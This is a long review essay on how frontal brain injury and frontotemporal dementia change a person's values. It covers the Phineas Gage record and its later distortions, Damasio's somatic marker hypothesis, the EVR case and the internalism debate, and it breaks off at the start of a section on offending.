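# Value change after brain injury and dementia, and the idea of an essential moral self

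## Phineas Gage and the terms needed to describe a change of values

Brain injury and dementia can change a person's character. Damage to the front of the brain sometimes makes a considerate person callous or reckless while leaving speech, memory and intelligence largely intact. Relatives often say that the patient is no longer the same person. Neurologists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about what that remark means and about what has changed in the patient. Most accounts start with Phineas Gage, an American railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the head in 1848.

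### The accident and the two doctors

On 13 September 1848 Gage, then twenty-five, was packing gunpowder into a drill hole to blast rock near Cavendish, Vermont. The powder exploded and drove his tamping iron, a pointed rod three feet seven inches long and over thirteen pounds in weight, under his left cheekbone, behind the eye and out through the top of his head. He spoke within minutes, rode to his hotel sitting up in an ox cart and climbed the stairs with a little help. Two days later he became delirious. An infection set in, he sank towards coma, and the people nursing him got a coffin ready. John Harlow, a local doctor four years out of medical school, opened an abscess on the fourteenth day and drained eight ounces of pus. By the end of November Gage was home in New Hampshire.

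Harlow's first paper on Gage, *Passage of an Iron Rod through the Head*, a letter of November 1848, dealt almost entirely with the surgery. It noted that Gage's memory was perfect, but that he would not take $1000 for a few pebbles, was "very childish", and had a desire to be outdoors and on his way home that his friends could not control. Harlow left Gage's "mental manifestations" for a later paper, *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, which he delivered to the Massachusetts Medical Society in 1868, eight years after Gage's death. It reported that the railway contractors had thought Gage their most capable foreman before the accident and would not take him back after it. Harlow wrote that Gage had become "fitful, irreverent, indulging at times in the grossest profanity". He showed little deference to other people, resented advice that went against his wishes, and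 dropped each plan for another almost as soon as he made it. His friends and acquaintances said he was "no longer Gage".

Henry Bigelow, professor of surgery at Harvard, described Gage differently. He observed him in Boston for some weeks in the winter of 1849–50, a little over a year after the accident. In *Case of Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head* (1850), Bigelow judged him "quite recovered in his faculties of body and mind", except for the loss of sight in one eye.

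*Phineas among the phrenologists* (Barker, 1995) traces part of the disagreement between Harlow and Bigelow to their training. Phrenology was the first theory to assign separate mental functions to different parts of the brain's surface. Its founder divided the brain into 27 "organs" for traits such as courage or religious veneration, and its practitioners judged the size of each organ from the bumps on the skull. Harlow had studied in Philadelphia under a physiologist who treated phrenology with respect, and he seems to have helped organise a course of phrenological lectures. He was therefore ready to see a change of character after the loss of one part of the brain. Bigelow had attended lectures in Paris by F. A. Longet, a leading opponent of the idea that different parts of the brain do different mental work. Longet had collected sixteen cases of severe brain wounds that left intelligence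 intact, and the view that Gage's mind was unharmed fitted this teaching well.

Harlow's description of Gage used the language of phrenology. He wrote of a lost balance between Gage's intellectual faculties and his "animal propensities", a phrase the *American Phrenological Journal* had used in 1851 when it attributed Gage's coarse behaviour to damage in the organs of benevolence and veneration. That article reported the change of character seventeen years before Harlow's address, so Harlow did not make it up late in life. But Barker thinks its author probably got the facts from Harlow, so it can't be counted as independent support.

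For two decades most American doctors accepted Bigelow's account. Barker found fourteen comments on the case in American medical journals before 1868. Eleven drew on Bigelow's version, and none of those eleven mentioned any mental deficit. Yet the two doctors may contradict each other less than they seem to. Macmillan (2008), a psychologist and historian who has spent decades checking the record, suggests in *Phineas Gage* that a doctor of that period who called a patient unimpaired probably meant that the patient's muscles and senses worked. If so, Bigelow was not examining what Harlow described. The strongest evidence for Harlow's account is the contractors' refusal to rehire Gage, since it was an action and not only an opinion, although Harlow is the only witness to their reasons.

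### What became of Gage

Harlow described the change in fewer than 200 words, by Macmillan's count, and did not say which part of Gage's remaining eleven and a half years the description covers. Gage's activities in those years are better documented than his character. He exhibited himself in New England towns and at Barnum's American Museum in New York, then worked for about eighteen months in a livery stable in Hanover, New Hampshire. In 1852, or perhaps 1854, he went to Chile, where he looked after horses and drove stagecoaches until about 1859.

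On the University of Akron's *Psychosocial Adaptation* page, Macmillan uses an 1860 advertisement to work out what the driving involved. The run from Valparaíso to Santiago covered 110 miles and took thirteen hours, starting at four in the morning. Before leaving, the driver had to make sure the horses were fed, groomed and harnessed. He then loaded luggage, collected fares, gave change and kept the passengers comfortable. Gage did this in a country whose language and customs were new to him. Henry Trevitt, a doctor who lived in Valparaíso in 1858 and 1859, said he had known Gage well there and that Gage had "no impairment whatever of his mental faculties".

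Trevitt's remark deserves some caution. He had not known Gage before the accident, his words survive only because another doctor wrote them down, and they are as vague as Bigelow's. Macmillan concedes in the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story* that nobody knows how well Gage did his job. Still, a man who abandoned every plan as soon as he made it could hardly have kept to a coach timetable for years, so it seems very unlikely that the injury ruined him for life.

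It is harder to tell what kind of recovery this was. Macmillan thinks the fixed routine of the work helped Gage relearn self-control, much as modern rehabilitation programmes impose a structure on the patient's day. That would explain steadier conduct, but it would not show that Gage had regained whatever regard for other people he had lost, because the routine of caring for horses could have steadied him without it.

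The early change may also have had causes other than the loss of brain tissue. Schleim (2022), in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science*, lists the infection, fever and coma, the psychological shock of the accident, disfigurement and people's reactions to it, and the progressive damage that ended in epilepsy. Schleim also wonders whether the contractors' refusal to rehire Gage provoked some of the insults that Harlow reported.

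The dates rule out some of these explanations. In a letter of 1848, Harlow already described Gage as childish and beyond his friends' control, months before Gage asked for his job back, so the refusal cannot have started the trouble. Epilepsy cannot have started it either, because the first seizure came in February 1860, though it may well explain why Gage moved restlessly from farm to farm in his last months. Disfigurement fits badly with his willingness to show himself to paying crowds and with a photographic portrait, identified in 2008, in which he looks composed and rather self-assured, though he must have looked far worse in the first weeks. The dates do not rule out infection. The childishness appeared just as the fever was lifting, and the infection would itself have destroyed brain tissue.

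### How later writers tell the story

Little of this reaches most readers. Schleim searched a large database of scientific papers and found 32 journal articles on Gage, published between 1994 and 2020, that were suitable for analysis. Seven were historical overviews that compared the sources. Of the other 25, 23 (92%) described a change of personality and 13 (52%) described a psychopathic change, with lying, insults or violence. Only four (16%) reported that he found new work and lived a fairly stable life, and only one (4%) considered a cause other than the brain damage.

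Richard Griggs, a psychologist at the University of Florida, examined 23 introductory psychology textbooks. The British Psychological Society's *What the textbooks don’t tell you about Phineas Gage* (2015) reports that 21 of them covered Gage, but only four of those mentioned his years in Chile and only three described his mental recovery.

Recent papers still embellish Gage's story. *The neuroscience of respect*, a 2023 review, describes him as drinking to excess, and *Sexual assault by a gynecologist with two frontal lobe meningiomas*, a 2026 case report, describes him as violent. Harlow mentioned neither drinking nor violence. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) write that Gage no longer cared about other people's feelings, and they omit his time in Chile.

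Harlow wrote that Gage showed little deference after his injury, which describes his manners. He did not write that Gage stopped caring about people, and he reported Gage's mother's account that her son had conceived "a great fondness" for children, horses and dogs. If her memory was right, Gage had formed new attachments as well as lost restraint, which the standard story does not account for.

### The brain regions and the diseases

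The frontal lobes lie behind the forehead. Their foremost region, the prefrontal cortex, supports planning, self-restraint and weighing outcomes. Research on character focuses on its lower middle part, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), which links choices to feelings. The vmPFC overlaps with the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. *A neuroanatomical and cognitive model of impaired social behaviour in frontotemporal dementia* (Rouse, Binney and colleagues, 2024) reviews evidence that these areas register how rewarding an object or action is and help a person change their behaviour when the rewards change.

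Rouse and colleagues, like many others, cite Gage as a case of orbitofrontal damage. This is an educated guess, because Harlow obtained Gage's skull but nobody kept the brain. Researchers have been modelling the rod's path through the skull since the 1980s, and *Neuroscience still haunted by Phineas Gage* (Jarrett, 2012) describes their attempts. Hanna Damasio's team concluded in the 1990s that the rod had damaged both sides of the brain. Ten years later, Peter Ratiu's team used a three-dimensional reconstruction of Gage's skull and found damage only on the left, as Harlow had. In 2012 John Van Horn's team combined that skull with averaged brain scans of 110 men. They estimated that Gage lost about 4% of his cortical grey matter and had damage to 11% of his white matter, which connects brain regions. The broken connections included a tract that joins the frontal lobes to areas involved in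 emotion. Gage's own brain may have differed from the average, and no model can include what the infection destroyed, so his case is a poor test of what the vmPFC does.

Better evidence comes from patients whose brains doctors could scan. Some of them have a lesion, a limited area of damaged or missing brain tissue, which can result from an injury, a stroke, a tumour or surgery. An injury does most of its harm at once, and the patient may then partly recover. A tumour grows into or presses on the tissue around it, and removing it can do further damage. This happened to EVR, a much-studied patient whose character changed after surgeons removed a large tumour from above his eyes. Clinicians use the term "acquired sociopathy" for callous, irresponsible or rule-breaking conduct that begins after brain damage in someone with no history of it.

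Dementias damage the brain more slowly and over a wider area. Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) begins with changes in conduct, empathy and restraint, often while memory is still good. Patients may make hurtful remarks, treat strangers as intimates or ignore ordinary etiquette. The orbitofrontal cortex shrinks early and severely. Alzheimer's disease usually begins with failing memory, though personality can change as well. Rouse and colleagues warn that it is hard to say which region is responsible for a given symptom in frontotemporal dementia, because several shrink together. This is easier to determine when the damage is a single lesion.

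### Knowing a norm, feeling its force and acting on it

A value is something a person cares about. It normally shows in what the person judges good, feels strongly about and acts for. In healthy people, judgment, feeling and action agree well enough that nobody needs to separate them. After brain damage they can disagree, and we cannot tell from a description of conduct alone which of them has failed.

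Rouse and colleagues use the example of a grandparent hugging a crying child to separate knowledge from control. The grandparent has to know what tears mean and that the child is a grandchild. Patients with semantic dementia, a disease of the temporal lobes, gradually lose this knowledge and might hug a stranger's child by mistake. Patients with bvFTD keep more of the knowledge but have trouble using it. For instance, they are worse at adjusting how close they stand to someone depending on whether that person is a stranger or a relative.

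People with damage confined to the orbitofrontal cortex show an even sharper split between knowledge and behavior. They can state social norms correctly. But when the rewarded choice in a task changes partway through, they have trouble switching to the new one, even though they understand the rules.

Feeling is another element. Scheffer and colleagues write that patients with vmPFC damage show weaker bodily arousal when they look at pictures of people in pain. In another experiment they describe, participants overheard someone talk about a personal tragedy, then played a game in which they divided money with a partner. Healthy participants gave more when they believed the partner was suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not.

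Scheffer and colleagues tested whether patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) are unwilling to empathise or just bad at it. They compared 13 people with vmPFC lesions, 13 with lesions elsewhere and 16 with no brain damage. In each of 40 trials, participants chose between two decks of cards and then saw a photograph of a refugee child. Choosing one deck meant concentrating on what the child was feeling, and choosing the other meant describing how the child looked. The vmPFC group chose the feeling deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other lesions and 37% for healthy participants, although the researchers had predicted that the vmPFC group would avoid it. In a second version of the task, the three groups chose to imagine another person's reaction to a picture 33%, 33% and 31% of the time, respectively.

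So a patient may still be willing to attend to other people's feelings after losing much of the skill needed to do it. The groups were small, though, and choosing a card in a laboratory requires no sacrifice, unlike sitting up with a sick relative.

These distinctions matter for explaining Gage's swearing. He may have stopped believing that reverence and courtesy were worth anything. He may have believed it as firmly as ever but felt nothing when he offended people. Or he may have felt strongly about offending them, but a moment too late to stop himself. Harlow's notes are consistent with all three explanations, and *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* points out that no one ever made a detailed psychological assessment of Gage.

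### Two senses of "the same person"

The friends' remark is also ambiguous. Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which is being the same individual over time however much that individual changes, from qualitative similarity, which is being alike in character or features. Two new coins from the same die are almost perfectly similar, but they are not the same coin. A woman of eighty is the same individual as the baby she once was, even though she has very little in common with that baby. Similarity comes in degrees, but numerical identity, as most people understand it, is all-or-nothing.

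When Gage's friends said he was "no longer Gage," they most likely meant that he had become very unlike himself. Taken literally, the phrase would mean that Gage's mother lost her son in the autumn of 1848, and that the man who later asked for the foreman's job back had never held it. Nobody around him behaved as if they believed that. The contractors saw him as a former employee who had changed for the worse and refused to rehire him, and his mother took him in when he fell ill.

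Some people who say a patient is no longer the same person may mean it literally, and they may sometimes be right. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that a deep enough change of moral character affects whether someone is still the same person, and experimenters have tested whether ordinary people agree.

### Who can testify to a change

Doctors usually see a patient only after the change, with no earlier personality test for comparison. In bvFTD, the disease may begin years before anyone suspects it, so it is also unclear when the "before" period ended. Researchers therefore depend on informant reports, in which a relative or carer describes how the patient used to be and how the patient is now.

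Those descriptions can be distorted in obvious ways. The informant usually gives them after learning the diagnosis, often while grieving or worn out, and may remember the earlier person as kinder than he was. In Slate's *From a virtuous foreman to a sociopathic drifter*, the science writer Sam Kean observes that some people are rude or flighty by nature, so judging whether a patient has changed requires having known him beforehand. Kean also notes that nobody who knew Gage intimately left a statement. Harlow relayed what Gage's mother remembered.

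Harlow's account of Gage's later life contains errors. He dated Gage's death to 1861, although he was corresponding with Gage's mother, and burial records place it in May 1860. He also wrote that the tamping iron was Gage's constant companion for the rest of his life, but museum records show that Gage had left it at Harvard and requested its return in 1854. If such plain facts were misreported within a few years, recollections of how respectful Gage used to be deserve even less trust.

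Researchers cannot simply do without informants, however. People with prefrontal damage often pass standard tests of memory, language and reasoning, and it is the family who notice that something is wrong. The best studies set informants' descriptions beside other evidence, such as scans, experiments or the patient's own answers. With evidence of that sort it is possible to make some headway on three questions that Gage's case raises and cannot settle:

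1. Does such damage change what a person values, or only the ability to feel those values and act on them?
2. Is moral character what makes someone numerically the same person, or do people who talk that way mean that the patient has become less like the old self, or less good?
3. Does a physical change to a brain correspond to fine-tuning a language model, which is further training that alters the stored numbers behind its behaviour, or to prompting it, which changes only the text it receives?

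## The view that frontal damage removes feeling and leaves values in place

The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa gave the best-known account of what people lose after damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC). In their view, these patients still know what conduct is decent and sensible, and can argue the point as well as anyone, but they no longer have the feeling that normally comes with the thought of doing something cruel or foolish. Damasio and his colleagues held that without this feeling, the knowledge has little effect on what patients do. Much of the evidence for this view comes from a patient known as EVR.

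### EVR before and after his operation

EVR was an accountant with a family and a good position when, in his thirties, he developed a benign tumour above his eyes. Surgeons removed it, along with the underside and lower inner surfaces of both frontal lobes. When Paul Eslinger and Damasio described him in 1985, the change in his behaviour had lasted eight years. He had lost his job, put his savings into a partnership despite warnings from people close to him, and gone bankrupt. He had also divorced, hastily remarried and divorced again. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, quotes the 1985 report's observation that EVR needed two hours to get ready for work and spent some days entirely on shaving and washing his hair.

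His intelligence test scores were superior and a neurological examination found nothing wrong, so he seemed to be malingering. Brain scans then showed a lesion confined to the orbital and lower inner frontal cortex. Patients with damage higher up or further out on the frontal lobes did not have his problems, which suggests the location mattered.

Little in EVR's history is wicked, and Greene and Haidt (2002) remark that patients like him are more likely to hurt themselves than other people. Although he became the model for "acquired sociopathy", his case illustrates a ruined life better than callousness. This matters when writers use him to explain how a kind person turned cruel.

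In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether EVR had forgotten how people ought to behave. They gave him social problems on paper and asked him to suggest solutions and predict what would follow from each. They also gave him a standard interview about moral dilemmas, which is scored on the reasons a person gives. EVR did as well as healthy people or better. Damasio recalls in his 1994 book *Descartes' Error* that EVR, after listing many workable options, said he still wouldn't know what to do.

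The next experiments tested feeling by measuring skin conductance, which electrodes on the hand can detect rising when emotional arousal makes people sweat slightly. In *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990) found that frontal patients responded abnormally to socially meaningful stimuli but normally to a loud noise. Damasio (1996) describes the method in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*. Healthy people, patients with damage outside the frontal lobes and patients with vmPFC damage on both sides looked at neutral pictures, such as landscapes, and disturbing ones, such as mutilated bodies. The first two groups sweated in response to the disturbing pictures, but the vmPFC patients did not. The vmPFC patients did sweat after a startling noise or a deep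 breath, so their sweat glands were working. According to *Descartes' Error*, one patient said afterwards that he could tell the pictures ought to disturb him, but they didn't.

That remark is about the closest evidence that someone can know a value without feeling it. But the researchers had picked vmPFC patients who already made bad decisions in daily life, so the result shows that flat responses and bad decisions occur in the same patients, not how often vmPFC damage produces either.

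### How a feeling could steer a choice

Damasio's explanation is the somatic marker hypothesis. "Somatic" means bodily, and a somatic marker is a bodily state, or the brain's imitation of one, that tags an option as good or bad. Take a man who has promised to spend Saturday evening with his sick mother and then gets an invitation to a party. On Damasio's hypothesis, his decision goes roughly like this:

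1. Years ago he let somebody down, saw the person's face and felt wretched. His vmPFC recorded a link between that kind of situation and that kind of feeling. The facts themselves are on record elsewhere in the brain, and the feeling needs no storage because the body can produce it again.
2. The invitation makes him picture his mother waiting. As the relevant facts come back to him, the link in the vmPFC becomes active too and sets off the old emotion through structures such as the amygdala.
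3. His stomach sinks and his brain registers the change. Sometimes the brain skips the body and goes straight to the pattern of activity that a sinking stomach would have caused. Damasio calls this the "as if body loop" and thinks it may be the commoner route.
4. The bad feeling attaches to the thought of going to the party. He may notice it as a pang, or it may bias him without his noticing anything.
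5. The party drops out of serious consideration, and he can save his reasoning for what remains, such as whether to bring dinner.

After vmPFC damage, the second step fails. The man remembers his promise, knows that his mother will be hurt, and would say, if asked, that breaking the promise is wrong. But the thought of her waiting affects him no more than the thought of the buffet. Damasio writes that the options become "virtually equalized", so the patient must either reason through them slowly by logic alone or pick on impulse. This would explain both EVR's lost mornings and his rash investment, though perhaps too easily, since a theory that predicts both indecision and recklessness is hard to disprove.

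Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, argues that the name "somatic marker hypothesis" covers two claims. The first is that people need somatic states to prefer anything, and so to reach any decision. The second is that somatic states help people take account of long-term outcomes. A patient without markers should barely be able to choose if the first claim is right, but should choose readily and badly if the second is.

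### The gambling task

Damasio's group built a card game, now called the Iowa Gambling Task, to detect in the laboratory a problem that ordinary tests had missed in these patients. The player gets $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from any of four decks, one at a time, until the experimenter stops the game after 100 cards. Every card in decks A and B pays $100, and every card in decks C and D pays $50, but some cards also carry a fine. Ten cards from A or B bring in $1,000 and cost $1,250 in fines, a net loss of $250. Ten cards from C or D bring in $500 and cost $250 in fines, a net gain of $250. Players can't calculate these totals as they go. Even people with superior memory and intelligence, whom the researchers asked to keep track aloud, could not give the net figure for each deck.

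The 44 healthy players tried all the decks and gradually settled on C and D by about halfway. The six vmPFC patients kept preferring A and B until they had lost the whole loan and needed to borrow more. The patients did not choose at random and had no great difficulty choosing, which fits the second of Colombetti's two claims better than the first.

The group then measured skin responses during play. In the few seconds before they took a card from a bad deck, healthy players began to sweat, and they sweated more as the game went on. The patients never sweated in anticipation, although they sweated normally when they lost money.

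The researchers tested whether the patients were just greedy for large wins or indifferent to losses. They changed the game so that the punishments came up front and the rewards were unpredictable. Either trait should have made the patients behave differently in this version, but they behaved as before. Damasio concluded that the future, good or bad, had too little influence on them.

The main objection to the skin-response evidence is that players may sweat because they already know which decks are bad. A player who has worked out that deck A loses money will be nervous about touching it, and in that case the sweating results from the reasoning and does nothing to guide it. Damasio raised this possibility himself but thought it less plausible, partly for evolutionary reasons and partly because players seemed to start sweating long before they had any notion that some decks were worse. A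 2004 study by Tiago Maia and James McClelland weakened the second reason. They questioned players in more detail during the game and found that those who chose well could usually say which decks were better.

In the standard game, the bad decks start with a run of wins, so players first learn to prefer them and then have to unlearn that preference. In 2005, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the losses showed early, and patients with vmPFC damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients' trouble may instead be in switching away from a choice that used to win, which is what Rouse and colleagues describe after orbitofrontal damage.

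According to Dunn and Lawrence, the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis comes largely from this one task, so these results weaken the hypothesis considerably. They do less to weaken the broader claim that patients keep their knowledge and lose some of their feeling, because that claim also rests on the picture experiment and EVR's answers.

A more recent case makes it even harder to attribute patients' social problems to poor gambling decisions. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) describes MJ, a 59-year-old man with vmPFC damage on both sides. Twenty-nine years earlier, he had fallen on railings when someone attacked him from behind. He returned to his job and kept it, but he sometimes hugged strangers, and he seems to have less empathy than other people. He can spend more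 than half an hour choosing from a restaurant menu.

MJ played a game in which he chose one of two coloured squares and then bet on his choice. Each square won either 30% or 70% of the time, and the odds changed every dozen turns or so. He won £114, more than any of the 33 healthy players, who averaged about £14, or the 16 patients with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex, who averaged about £8. He did not pick winning squares significantly more often than the other players, but he bet high when his choice was likely to win, and his bets depended less on his previous bet than healthy players' bets did. MJ is only one patient, and this game differs from the Iowa task, but a general inability to learn from gains and losses can't be what makes him hug strangers.

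### Anger and missed signals

Some patients with vmPFC damage are volatile, whereas we would expect them to be calm if the damage simply removed feeling. MJ, for example, can lose his temper for up to an hour over something minor, and is then puzzled when his partner explains how upsetting it was.

Michael Koenigs and Daniel Tranel, also at Iowa, ran the best-known experiment on this in 2007. They used the ultimatum game, which the review *The neurobiology of moral sense* (Marazziti, Baroni and colleagues, 2013) explains. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A person who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people refuse very low offers because they resent them. Patients with vmPFC damage refused unfair offers more often than healthy people or patients with damage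 elsewhere in the brain. Koenigs and Tranel suggested that the vmPFC patients had trouble controlling their anger.

Marazziti and colleagues link anger and disgust at unfair treatment to the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the anterior insula and the amygdala. A lesion limited to the vmPFC could leave these regions working but remove something that normally restrains them.

Damasio's supporters can reply that the hypothesis concerns feelings that come from imagining later outcomes, while an insult is happening now. A patient might feel the insult in full but hardly feel the loss of money that would be paid only after the game. A 2009 study by Laura Moretti and colleagues fits this reading. Their vmPFC patients refused more unfair offers than healthy people did when the money was an abstract sum to be paid later, but not when the cash was in view.

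I find the reply reasonable as a defence of the hypothesis, but it gives up the simple version of the view.

Taking offence at an unfair split of ten dollars, unlike reacting to a loud noise, requires a person to understand shares and care about fair treatment. At least one social concern therefore still arouses strong feeling in these patients, although it is a concern for themselves. They may have lost feeling about things that are distant or imagined, or that happen to somebody else.

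Other studies suggest that the patients' knowledge is less intact than EVR's answers on paper implied. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with ventromedial damage, 9 with damage to the upper outer part of the prefrontal cortex and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the ventromedial group did worse than the volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) describes J.S., who became aggressive and callous after an injury that included the orbitofrontal cortex. He was bad at recognising angry faces and at saying when a character in a story would be angry or embarrassed. The paper's explanation is that healthy people hold back partly because they expect others to be angry with them, and that J.S. lacked this expectation.

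On this explanation, a patient could behave callously even though his values and much of his feeling are intact. A husband who sincerely thinks it wrong to humiliate his wife will keep doing it if he can't see that she is humiliated. A written questionnaire would not reveal the problem, because it describes what everyone feels.

### Does a moral judgement always motivate?

Philosophers took an interest in these patients because of an older dispute between motivational internalists and externalists. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely makes a moral judgement is necessarily motivated, at least a little, to act on it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* explains that self-interest may override this motivation. But if a woman says she ought to visit a friend in hospital and has no motivation at all to go, internalists would say she has not really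 made the judgement. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They think moral judgements usually motivate people because of something else about those people, such as a wish to be good.

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, calls vmPFC patients "walking counterexamples" to internalism. The argument has three premises:

1. If internalism is true, anyone who believes that an act is right in certain circumstances is motivated to do it in those circumstances.
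2. People who damage the vmPFC as adults still have normal moral beliefs and make moral judgements.
3. These patients are not motivated to act on those beliefs.

If all three hold, internalism is false. *Moral Motivation* lists several weaker theses an internalist could adopt instead, on which moral judgement motivates only people who are psychologically normal, or rational, or virtuous. Roskies replies that these versions are too weak to be interesting. That seems right about "normal" if the word just excludes anyone whom moral judgement doesn't motivate. It is less obviously right about "rational", because EVR also badly damaged his own interests, so one could call him irrational without mentioning morality.

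Michael Cholbi disputed the second premise in 2006. He accepted that the patients reason well about morality, understand moral concepts and lack moral motivation, but he doubted that they believe what they say. Roskies (2006) sets out Cholbi's arguments and answers them in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*.

Cholbi first argues that good reasoning does not require belief. Someone can see that if enslaving people is wrong then selling them is wrong, without believing that either is wrong. Roskies replies that when the patients are asked whether it is wrong to sell human beings, they say yes, as healthy people do, and nobody can reach that answer from the conditional statement alone.

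Cholbi also argued that people who hold a belief characteristically act on it, and that these patients don't. Roskies replies that if "characteristically" means "always", Cholbi has assumed the internalism he set out to defend, and that if it means "usually", the patients may be exceptions.

Cholbi's third argument is that the patients are poor at reading other minds and may therefore be poor at reading their own. Roskies notes that the patients did badly at spotting a faux pas, which requires working out how someone feels, but passed the standard tests of whether a person understands that others can hold false beliefs. Neither result suggests that the patients are wrong about their own opinions.

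Roskies's argument is stronger than Cholbi's. Cholbi would need to explain why a vmPFC lesion would wipe out moral beliefs, or turn them into mere suppositions, while the patient keeps giving the same answers. Roskies's simpler explanation is that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, so damage in adults disconnects moral thought from emotion and motivation.

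Roskies's explanation has some support, though from only two patients, who were injured in early childhood and differ from EVR in the way it predicts. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, Anderson, Damasio and Bechara report that these patients' social and moral reasoning was itself defective, unlike that of patients injured as adults. Greene and Haidt add that the two lied, stole, neglected their children and were sometimes violent, without apparent remorse, and that they reasoned about right and wrong mainly in terms of avoiding punishment.

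Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine gave a different reply in *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. Roskies cites them, among other philosophers, for the suggestions that such patients use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, to report what other people call wrong, and that they are motivated after all. Kennett and Fine also stress the difference between saying what somebody ought to do in a story and judging, in the middle of a situation, "I ought to do this now". Internalism is about the second kind of judgement, but Saver and Damasio tested the first. Jasser likewise lists difficulty in turning abstract moral claims into first-person, practical knowledge among the typical effects of vmPFC damage. EVR may have known that a man should not gamble his family's savings without ever thinking, as he signed the papers, that he was doing so.

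Jasser objects that the patients' failures are not specifically moral. The patients neglect their health, money and plans as readily as their obligations, and the gambling task tests prudence. Jasser concludes that internalism should concern what a person judges she ought to do all things considered, and that the patients do not refute this version. The first conclusion is persuasive, but the second does not follow. A patient who judges that, all things considered, he should get dressed, but spends the day washing his hair, looks like a counterexample to the wider thesis too.

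The third premise is the weakest part of Roskies's argument. Internalism requires only that a moral judgement bring some motivation, however slight, so a counterexample must be someone who makes the judgement and has no motivation at all. Bad conduct can't establish that, since a weak motive may always be outweighed by stronger ones. Flat skin responses can't establish it either, because they measure arousal, and people often do things they care about without being measurably aroused. In the study by Scheffer and colleagues, vmPFC patients chose to attend to a refugee child's feelings about as often as other people did, which is a small sign that some motivation survives. The patients show that moral conduct can differ greatly from moral judgement, which is awkward for internalists, but the evidence doesn't show that they have no motivation to follow their judgements.

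### Values without feeling or action

A patient who did fit Roskies's description might sincerely say that a father should look after his children, yet feel nothing at the thought of failing his own and do nothing for them. Would he still value them?

Roskies compares vmPFC patients with people who have damage to the hippocampus, a structure needed for forming new memories. These people keep many memories from before the damage, and nobody doubts that they believe what they remember. The comparison works well for moral beliefs but less well for values, because a person can believe that something is good without caring about it. Many people, for example, sincerely think that opera is a great art but never want to hear any. If the father's regard for his children has become like that, he still has an opinion about them but no longer values them.

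A more generous description is that the father might still care, but his caring is blocked, much as a pianist with a broken wrist still knows how to play and will not need new lessons once it heals. This is a claim about what he would do if the block were removed, so it needs evidence about that. If his old concern returned along with his feelings, without his having to relearn it, that would be a good reason to think it had been there throughout.

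A person's behaviour might also reveal a value indirectly while the block is still in place. A man who knows that his feelings no longer warn him, and who cares how his actions affect his family, could give his brother control of his bank account or ask his wife to stop him when he is being rude. EVR did nearly the opposite when he went into business against advice. MJ went to a clinic twenty-nine years after his injury, but at his new partner's prompting.

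## The view that dementia can change what a person cares about

Damasio's account of frontal damage fits a patient like EVR, who kept giving sensible answers about how people should live, better than it fits people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD). Many people with bvFTD stop caring about relatives they were devoted to, and a few take up causes or beliefs they used to reject. A loss of feeling could explain why a man no longer visits his mother, but it does not explain well why a conservative woman of 63 began confronting strangers with anti-conservative opinions.

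### How the disease spreads

Frontotemporal dementia, the family of diseases that includes bvFTD, usually begins in middle age. Scientific American's *When Character Crumbles* gives one estimate of 15 cases per 100,000 people aged 45 to 64, and puts the time from onset to death at roughly eight years. Misfolded proteins, mainly tau or TDP-43, collect in the brain and gradually destroy its cells, as Veggi and Roveta (2025) explain in *Neurodegenerative Disorders in Criminal Offending and Cognitive Decline Among Aging Inmates*.

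In bvFTD the damage centres on a group of connected regions that includes the vmPFC, the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes), the anterior insula (which registers the state of the body) and the amygdala. Several of these belong to the salience network, which directs attention to whatever matters most at the moment, such as a child's cry. The disease spreads through the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, and also damages the fibres that connect them. It affects the back of the brain later, so a patient may still find his way home and remember his wife's birthday but see no reason to acknowledge it.

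*Do You Remember Who You Are?* (Gligorov and Langston, 2021) lists the six symptoms doctors look for: disinhibition, apathy, loss of empathy, compulsive or ritual behaviour, changes in eating, and poor planning with memory largely spared. A diagnosis requires three of them.

Apathy, loss of empathy and disinhibition are easy to confuse. Suppose a man's wife slips on the stairs and breaks her wrist. If he is apathetic, he may stay in his chair because he no longer starts much, even things he used to do for his own pleasure. If he has lost empathy, he may drive her to hospital when she asks, but grumble about his late lunch and be unmoved by her pain. If he is disinhibited, he may be upset for her and still make a lewd joke to the nurse. His wife might say in any of these cases that he no longer cares about her, but only the loss of empathy clearly fits that description.

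Brain scans are of limited help in telling apathy from disinhibition. *The Role of the Right Hemisphere in Emotional and Behavioral Disorders* reviews a study that linked both symptoms to damage in the orbital and lower frontal cortex. The study also linked apathy to damage in the inner frontal cortex and the upper outer frontal cortex, and disinhibition to damage in the insula. Most patients have some mixture of the symptoms anyway.

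### Offending

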